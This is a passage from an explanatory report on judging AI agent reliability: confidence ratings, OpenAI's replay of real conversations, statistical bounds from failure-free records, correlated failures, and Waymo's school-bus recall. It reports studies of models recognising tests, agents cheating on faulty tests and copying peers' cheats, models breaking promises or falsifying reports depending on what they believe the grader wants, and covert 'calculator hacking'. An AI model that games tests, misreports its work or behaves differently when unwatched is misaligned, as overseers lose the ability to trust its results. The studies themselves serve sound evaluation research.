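| Code changes, before the work | 0.53–0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Research questions, at the end | 0.74–0.92 | Li and colleagues |
| General and customer-service tasks | 0.54–0.75 | Princeton |
| Physical or simulated surroundings | 0.53–0.93 | *EmbodiedMonitor* |

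Newer models are mostly better calibrated. On the airline jobs, calibration rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5 (1 is perfect) and discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, discrimination has not noticeably improved, and some of the latest models do worse. A model's internal activity may provide better signals. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that methods that read this activity beat methods that use only the model's visible output in all nine combinations of model and task tested. Customers who rent a closed model cannot access its internal activity.

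How useful an agent's confidence ratings are depends on how much a team can review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the team has time to read 300, and its reviewers catch 80% of the faults they read. If the ratings are unrelated to whether a change is faulty, those 300 changes will contain about 30 faulty ones, and the overall catch rate *c* will be 24%. If the 300 changes with the lowest ratings contain 80 of the faulty ones, *c* rises to 64% with the same amount of review. The team can find out how well the ratings identify faulty changes only by also checking a random sample of the changes the agent was sure about. Even good ratings will miss some failures, because an agent that misunderstood the request can be correct that its change does what it thought was asked.

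### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Benchmarks use tasks that someone chose, often because they are hard. Developers of widely used models can instead test a new model on what people really ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way of doing this, called Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message.
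2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades each reply for every behaviour on the list, and the share of replies that show a behaviour becomes the forecast for it.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

For example, the forecast for hateful content from GPT-5.4 was 25 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 39, about 1.6 times as high.

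*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and in rare cases the error was near a factor of 10. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while appearing to search.

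The researchers preregistered their GPT-5.4 forecasts by filing them publicly with the rules for scoring them. They filed the first set before release, then improved the simulation and filed a revised set six weeks later. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. This guards against fitting the forecasts to the results, although only the first set could have informed the decision to release.

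On average, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, though they came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours. OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation came closer on eight of the 11. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and picking out those behaviours afterwards puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

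The evidence is stronger that the method can predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

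To find the source of the errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4's own past conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real rates then had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change.

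Accurate forecasts can still miss failures because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. If a grader overlooks a subtle kind of deception before release, it will also overlook it afterward, and the two rates will agree. The simulation also covered only one reply per conversation and left out business accounts, file attachments and the coding agent Codex.

The method cannot detect behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles ten million messages could have 50 cases of a behaviour at that rate, and the simulation might not show one. For rarer failures, OpenAI still relies on deliberately trying to provoke them, and other researchers extrapolate from the most extreme test results.

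### Simulating agents, and testing from outside

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent acts on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a trial with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They gave this simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

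To check how realistic their simulation was, Williams and colleagues showed a judging model pairs of real and simulated records and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work in this setting, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. Both results suggest that the simulation is realistic, but neither tests a forecast. Williams and colleagues did make forecasts for GPT-5.5, but they did not report how these compared with its behaviour after release.

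Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for recent models were typically within a factor of about three of the real rate. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts were only somewhat worse when the grader could not see the model's reasoning, as would be the case for an outsider.

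The public data worked badly for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts for the six behaviours most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tool results, had errors about 37 times as large as forecasts for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that, since 95% of all forecasts were off by no more than a factor of 11. Still, WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and replaying them can't reveal failures in kinds of work they don't contain.

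### Models that recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to tell that they are being tested, which they usually can in traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of records from traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised many tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

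That result shows only what a model can recognise when asked. To learn what a model thinks about while working, the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about how overseers would judge or grade it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 29% of tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks.

The ability to tell tests from real use is widespread among AI models and growing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models sort 746 records into tests and real use. Their discrimination scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three closed model families.

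If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results will be a poor guide to how it behaves in real work. It may behave well in a test because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising the test had been making it behave better, though he noted that questions about causation remain.

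Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise distinguishes recognising a test from acting differently because of it. The 99% figure therefore means that a team can't assume a model behaves the same way at work as in tests, not that 99% of test results are wrong. The size of the difference probably varies by model and by test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

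Replays may not remove the problem completely. The 5.1% figure comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, whereas before a release the new model has to continue those of an older one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a conversation affects how test-like it seems to other models, and that regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. Developers could check for this by comparing recognition rates on replays of old and new models' conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) already includes a related comparison, between how often the model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. The similar rates are only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

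### What a team can do without such data

Most teams that deploy an agent don't have a million conversations to replay, but they do have records of their own past work. A software team could have the agent redo 200 old tasks with known outcomes, chosen to roughly match the team's usual mix of work, with the code restored to its state before each task. The team should hide the later history, where the agent could find the answer, and give the agent no access to live systems. Real tasks in a real codebase will probably also look less like a test than benchmark tasks do.

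The team can also follow the research by running some tasks several times, rewording some requests, making a few tools fail, asking the agent how confident it is, and grading failures by the harm they would have done. If it can do 1,000 runs, it should usually use them on many different tasks rather than on repeats, because when failures are repeatable, five runs of one task give little more information about *p* than one run. A test of 200 tasks has only about an 18% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks.

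The results apply only to the set-up the team tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks record this set-up in a profile for each agent they deploy. The profile states how much the agent does without approval, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. It also sets minimum standards, an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it, such as a new model or wider permissions. An agent that falls below a minimum safety standard gets no profile, however good its average. Every claim in the profile must be testable. For instance, the claim that a person approves each important action fails if the logs show people approving by reflex, as many of the developers in the earlier surveys seem to do. The proposal is still a working draft, but a team in any industry could write such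 a page in an afternoon.

The team can then use the test results to calculate how good its review has to be. Suppose the agent failed on 4% of routine edits and 15% of database migrations, and the team can tolerate five failures getting past review per 1,000 tasks of either kind. Reviewers would have to catch at least 87.5% of the faulty edits and about 97% of the faulty migrations. A team that has never measured its catch rate has no grounds to assume it can catch 97%, so it would be reasonable to start by reviewing every edit and not assigning migrations to the agent.

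Before release, the team should also write down how many failures it expects, as OpenAI did. A 4% failure rate would mean 40 failures in the first 1,000 edits. If reviewers find only 15, the agent may be failing less often than it did in the test, or the reviewers may be missing more than half of its failures.

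## What a record without failures proves

After release, an agent may work for weeks without anyone seeing it fail. If it has done 300 tasks and failed on none, its true failure rate is still almost certainly higher than the zero observed. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would get through 300 of them without a failure about three times in four. The team can more usefully estimate the highest failure rate that would still give the agent a reasonable chance of producing such a record.

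The calculations here assume that the team notices every failure. Reviewers miss some, so real bounds are looser than these.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, and the result of one task has no bearing on the next, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bad agents can have lucky streaks, but the worse the agent, the less likely a long streak becomes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of the streak has dropped to 5%:

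(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a team that has seen 300 runs without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 such runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on *p* | Time needed at 100 tasks a month | Time needed at 10,000 tasks a month |
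|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 months | 1 day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 years | 9 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 25 years | 3 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 250 years | 2.5 years |

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%. Demonstrating that accuracy takes between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. A single user will never collect that many. A large organisation might, but its supplier will probably replace the model before the organisation reaches 300,000.

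*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. If 100 teams each had an agent that fails on 1% of tasks, about five of them would see 300 clean runs, and those five would be the most likely to tell others how reliable their agent is.

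If the agent fails once, the team needs about 470 runs in total, instead of 300, to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

Teams often care more about how long a run without failures will last than about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer that question for a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that the observer initially knows nothing about λ and so treats every value as equally plausible.

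The chance of seeing no failure in time *t*₀ is e^(−λ*t*₀). By Bayes' theorem, the observer's belief about λ after the test is proportional to the starting belief multiplied by this chance, which gives the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). For any particular λ, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging that over what the observer now believes about λ gives

chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

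When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a clean record has even odds of lasting as long again. After 30 clean days, a team that knows nothing else about its agent should put the chance of a clean day tomorrow at 97%, another 30 clean days at 50% and a clean year at about 8%.

Zhao and colleagues found that if an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the number of clean runs they need differs by only one from the number required by the classical calculation behind the rule of three. Such an observer can read the bound the way most people want to, as a 95% probability that *p* is below 3/*n*.

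Hardly anyone starts out that ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting belief is unrealistic. A team that tested its agent before release already knows something about it. But only very strong prior knowledge can make up for a short record. In one of their examples, a program must have even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and its testers have watched it run for 1,000 hours without one. To conclude that it meets the requirement, they would have had to give it about a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began, so the test would have raised their estimate by only about four percentage points.

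### Why observation can't show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, which were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would have to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before the odds of another billion were even. They conclude that better statistics won't help, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. Even if engineers built a system that good, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

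A developer's good history doesn't add much either. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that the next product fails is 1 in 12, which is too high for an aircraft.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion from how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Finding and fixing failures during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the ones that remain are the rarest.

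Littlewood and Strigini also consider a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, its chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To show that the versions almost never fail together, engineers would have to observe joint failures at the same tiny rates, which brings back the original problem. They add that versions tend to fail together even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

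This matters for any team that hopes to get very high reliability by having three agents vote, because Kaddour and colleagues found that models can make the same mistakes.

Few agents need the reliability of an aircraft, and a target such as 99.9% takes a manageable number of failure-free runs to support. The argument applies to rare failures that would destroy a company's customer database. For these, Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system so that its safety doesn't depend on such reliable software. They cite draft British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so the plant needs separate protection. A team can do the same by keeping backups that the agent has no permission to access.

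### Starting only from beliefs the team can defend

Prior knowledge would help if people could state it honestly. But ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, a curve that gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence for a whole curve, so people choose one that looks plausible or makes the algebra easy. When the data contain no failures, the answer can depend heavily on that choice.

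Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the agent fails on no more than 0.1% of tasks." Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Take a team that wants to be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 1%, and whose only defensible belief is the 80% statement. Zhao and colleagues prove what the worst curve looks like when no failures have occurred. It puts all of the 80% at exactly 0.1%, because among the rates the team counts as good, this one is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, because a bad agent that is only slightly too bad is the hardest to expose. After *n* clean runs, the team's confidence is therefore at least

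0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

At *n* = 173, the good case contributes 0.8 × 0.841 = 0.673 and the bad case 0.2 × 0.176 = 0.035, so the confidence is 0.673/0.708, or 95%. The rule of three would have required 299 clean runs, so the team needs 126 fewer because of its prior belief.

| Prior confidence that *p* is at most 0.1% | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that *p* is at most 1% |
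|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

The prior reduces the number of runs needed only if it is above about 56%. A team with a weaker belief needs more runs than the rule of three suggests, because the method doesn't count optimism that the team hasn't justified. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. In a classical calculation, the RAND Corporation found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Someone 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer needs 69 million miles, and someone 10% confident needs 476 million.

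The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the one in the prior belief, no matter how many clean runs there are. Even after a million clean runs, the team above could not claim a failure rate of 0.05%, because its prior belief allows the good agents to have a failure rate of exactly 0.1%.

The basis for the 80% also matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out as good as hoped. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by ordinary means. For an agent, that favours narrow claims. A team that has checked that the agent's account can't delete anything can have good reason to believe the agent will never delete production data. It will rarely have such good reason to believe that the agent's code is right 99.9% of the time. If the team uses its pre-release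 tests to justify the prior, it must not also count them as clean runs.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much a seemingly neutral prior can assume. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and used the least favorable prior that fits them. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The original requirement was lower because of how the first prior spread probability within each range. They also point out that the least favorable prior can differ between claims, so a team has to repeat the calculation for each claim it wants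 to make.

### When one failure leads to another

All of these numbers, though not Butler and Finelli's warning about voting, rest on the assumption of independence, meaning that one task's result has no bearing on the next. Ordinary software already violates this assumption, for instance when a failure corrupts a program's memory and causes further failures. Agents that work together can violate it in a new way, because they read each other's work.

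In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

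Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 4% cheated when the file held only honest work, and 94% when it held a cheat that the check had accepted. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents' behavior was still not independent when an AI reviewer judged the submissions. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated.

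Clustering weakens the rule of three in proportion to the average cluster size. After *n* clean runs, the rate at which clusters start is at most about 3/*n* per task. If each cluster contains *m* failures on average, the failure rate could be as high as 3*m*/*n*. With clusters of ten, 3,000 clean runs support a claim of "below 1%", while independent runs would support "below 0.1%". The team would need 30,000 clean runs to support the stricter claim. If it collected its record from agents working alone, it has learned very little about the same agents with a shared file.

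Vaid's experiments probably overstate how often this happens in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task had a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model. But cheating also began without a planted example. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. A real team's instructions could easily include a sentence like that.

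Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. By the rule of three, this clean record supports a cheating rate below about 3.6% in this setting. But Vaid's usual design gave each of 14 problems to six agents. If agents facing the same problem always behave alike, there are only 14 independent results and the bound is about 20%. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two.

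### When the record comes from the wrong conditions

A bound applies to the mix of tasks that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and they note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. They saw no way to calculate reliability in one environment from a record in another.

If only the mix of tasks changes, a team can still adjust its upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose 30 of its 300 clean runs were database migrations and the other 270 were routine edits. If migrations grow from a tenth of the work to three tenths, no kind of task has become more than three times as common. As long as the agent handles each kind as well as before, the overall failure rate can't have more than tripled, so the bound rises from 1% to 3%. The bound for migrations alone is about 10%, because the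 team has only 30 clean runs of them, and there is no bound for kinds of task that never appeared in the sample.

No such adjustment exists for an agent that behaves differently because it believes someone is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks is wanted by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other's reversed these preferences.

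Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. In a model from early in the training of OpenAI's o3, the copy that believed the grader rewards finished tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty broke it 24% of the time. In a model from late in the same training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap widened similarly in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

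So a model can look honest under one belief about its grader and dishonest under another. A clean record collected under the first belief doesn't bound the failure rate under the second. More clean runs of the same kind don't help, because they only make the estimate of the failure rate under the first belief more precise.

These were unfinished models from a training run without safety training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to products. Højmark and colleagues varied what the model believed the grader wanted, but not whether it believed a grader was present. They infer that such a model might behave badly once nobody is checking, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

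If the inference is right, it affects teams that relax review because of a clean record, since the agent built that record while people were checking its work and will be working under different conditions once they stop. A record from ordinary work is still safer to rely on than one from benchmarks, where GPT-5.2 reasoned about being judged far more often.

### Modelling the doubt about independence

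Statisticians have a reply to the objection about clusters, which is to put the dependence into the model. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, do this with one extra number, *q*, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of *n* clean runs becomes

(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ⁻¹

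When *q* equals *p*, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *q* is higher, failures come in clusters that average 1/(1 − *q*) in length. At *q* = 0.9 the average is ten, which is the tenfold loosening calculated above. So if a team can put an upper bound on *q*, it can keep the rule of three and require more runs.

At *q* = 1, every test gives the same result, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − *p* however many tests there are. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would have almost a 99.99% chance of passing every test. An agent that behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it is being graded, and badly otherwise, would produce the same kind of record, as would a set of tests that are all too easy.

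Nobody knows *q* in advance, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor state how much she doubts independence and then take the worst case, as in conservative Bayesian inference. As clean runs accumulate, her confidence in the system rises at first, then falls towards zero. A million clean tests can come from a system that hardly ever fails or from a worse system whose tests all pass together. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly produce a failure within a million independent tests. But the worse system with linked tests is as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one, so a longer clean record is stronger evidence that the tests are linked.

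Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same researchers, extends the method. In one of its examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. Assuming independence gives a 99% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 21,000, but a 0.35% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated raises the bound to 1 in 10.

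This is a worst case, not necessarily a forecast, but it shows which doubts matter. Suspecting that one failure makes another less likely barely changes the result, while suspecting that successes cluster can destroy confidence in the system. Confidence also doesn't collapse if there is some chance that the system has no faults at all, as there might be with a simple shutdown mechanism. A team can't assume that chance exists for a general coding agent, but it may be reasonable to assume it for one narrow property, such as being unable to delete a database.

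A few failures can also help, because a mixed record rules out perfectly linked tests, which the agent would have either all passed or all failed. After some isolated failures, the assessor will need many more clean runs, but these can raise her confidence towards certainty provided that her initial suspicion of linked tests was weak. A team whose agent has failed twice in 50,000 varied tasks may therefore have a sounder basis for trusting it than a team that has never seen its agent fail.

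## Why rare failures surface late and how to forecast them

A new agent's most frequent failures appear within days. Once the team has dealt with them, the agent's record improves. The remaining failure modes are rarer, so the next failure takes longer to appear, and the team has more time to get used to success before it does.

### Frequent failure modes appear first

Littlewood and Strigini describe how this happens in ordinary software. A program starts with many faults, each causing failures at its own rate. If engineers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure, they tend to remove the high-rate faults early. The remaining faults take longer to show up, and fixing each one improves the program less.

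In one command and control system under test, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

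Suppose an agent has three failure modes, which occur once in 100, once in 10,000 and once in 1,000,000 tasks.

| Failure mode | Expected wait at 1,000 tasks a day | Expected wait at 20 tasks a day | Chance of appearing in 90 days at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 days | 5 days | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 days | 500 days | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 days | 137 years | 9% |

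A team that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day sees about ten failures a day until it fixes the most frequent failure mode, then one every ten days until it fixes the next, then probably none for years. A single user who gives the agent 20 tasks a day may work with it for more than a year before she sees even the second mode, which occurs about once in 10,000 tasks.

A rare failure mode can still account for most of the expected loss. If the 1-in-100 mode costs $100 each time, it costs $1 per task on average. If the 1-in-1,000,000 mode destroys a database worth $5 million, it costs $5 per task on average, and the team has a 91% chance of not seeing it in 90 days.

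Real agents probably have many rare failure modes, which slows progress further. With 1,000 modes that each occur once in 1,000,000 tasks, the team would see about one failure a day, almost always a new one. If it fixed every mode it saw, the failure rate would fall by only about 31% in a year.

This assumes that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out. Fixing an agent is harder, because a team that rents a model can't repair it. The team can change the instructions, take away a permission or add a test, but changing the instructions may only make the failure less frequent.

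### Other reasons for a late appearance

As use grows, a rare failure is likely to appear sooner, even if the agent hasn't changed. If a team goes from 1,000 tasks a day to 50,000, the expected wait for a 1-in-1,000,000 failure falls from nearly three years to 20 days. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect use on this scale to reveal behaviour nobody saw in development.

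A good record on routine edits also encourages teams to give agents new kinds of work, such as database migrations, which can fail in ways that routine edits couldn't reveal. As users gain experience, they also leave agents running for longer. If each action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 0.1% in a run of ten actions and 9.5% in a run of 1,000.

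Some failures appear only under conditions that rarely occur. An agent that mishandles the end of the financial year can show this only once a year, however many tasks it does in between. The team's 90,000 tasks since April therefore provide no evidence about that failure mode.

A failure can also happen early and go unnoticed for a long time. If an agent sets up backups wrongly, nobody may notice until someone needs to restore a file. If the agent makes this mistake every ten days and the first one takes six months to notice, the team will have about 18 bad backups by then.

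### The school-bus recall

Driverless cars do very different work from coding agents, but their failures are easier to trace because manufacturers file dated recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. By July 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened the investigation in October, after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a school bus while children were getting off.

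Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September.

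By Waymo's account, the fault surfaced about a week after the software that caused it came into wide use. The failure came late in the deployment, after 100 million miles, but most of those miles were driven on other versions of the software and so were evidence about those versions.

Measured per mile, the failure also looks rarer than it was. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars would have driven about 14 million miles in that time, which gives one citation for every 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus, so the failure rate per stopped bus must have been far higher. The recall report doesn't give the number of buses the cars met.

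Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. The city's school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in a letter dated 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those five cars may not have had the update yet. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December.

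That can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in a preliminary account. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The result was the same as before, but this time the error came from the human check.

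Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. That proportion is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year had passed since. Judging the fix would require comparing the number of violations per stopped bus before and after it.

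Two later Waymo recalls show other causes of delay. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. It applies to software going back to March 2022, but the only event it lists happened on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. Floods of that kind are rare, so four years of ordinary driving had done little to test how the software handled them.

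The other recall applied only to cars that could drive themselves on freeways, which is harder than driving on city streets. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April 2026, and seven entered closed lanes around San Francisco on one day in May. Because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, a rare condition can cause many of them to fail at once.

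### Estimating how much has not appeared

A failure log contains some information about failure modes that have not appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from the 1950s, uses the number of failure modes that have appeared exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures in the log.

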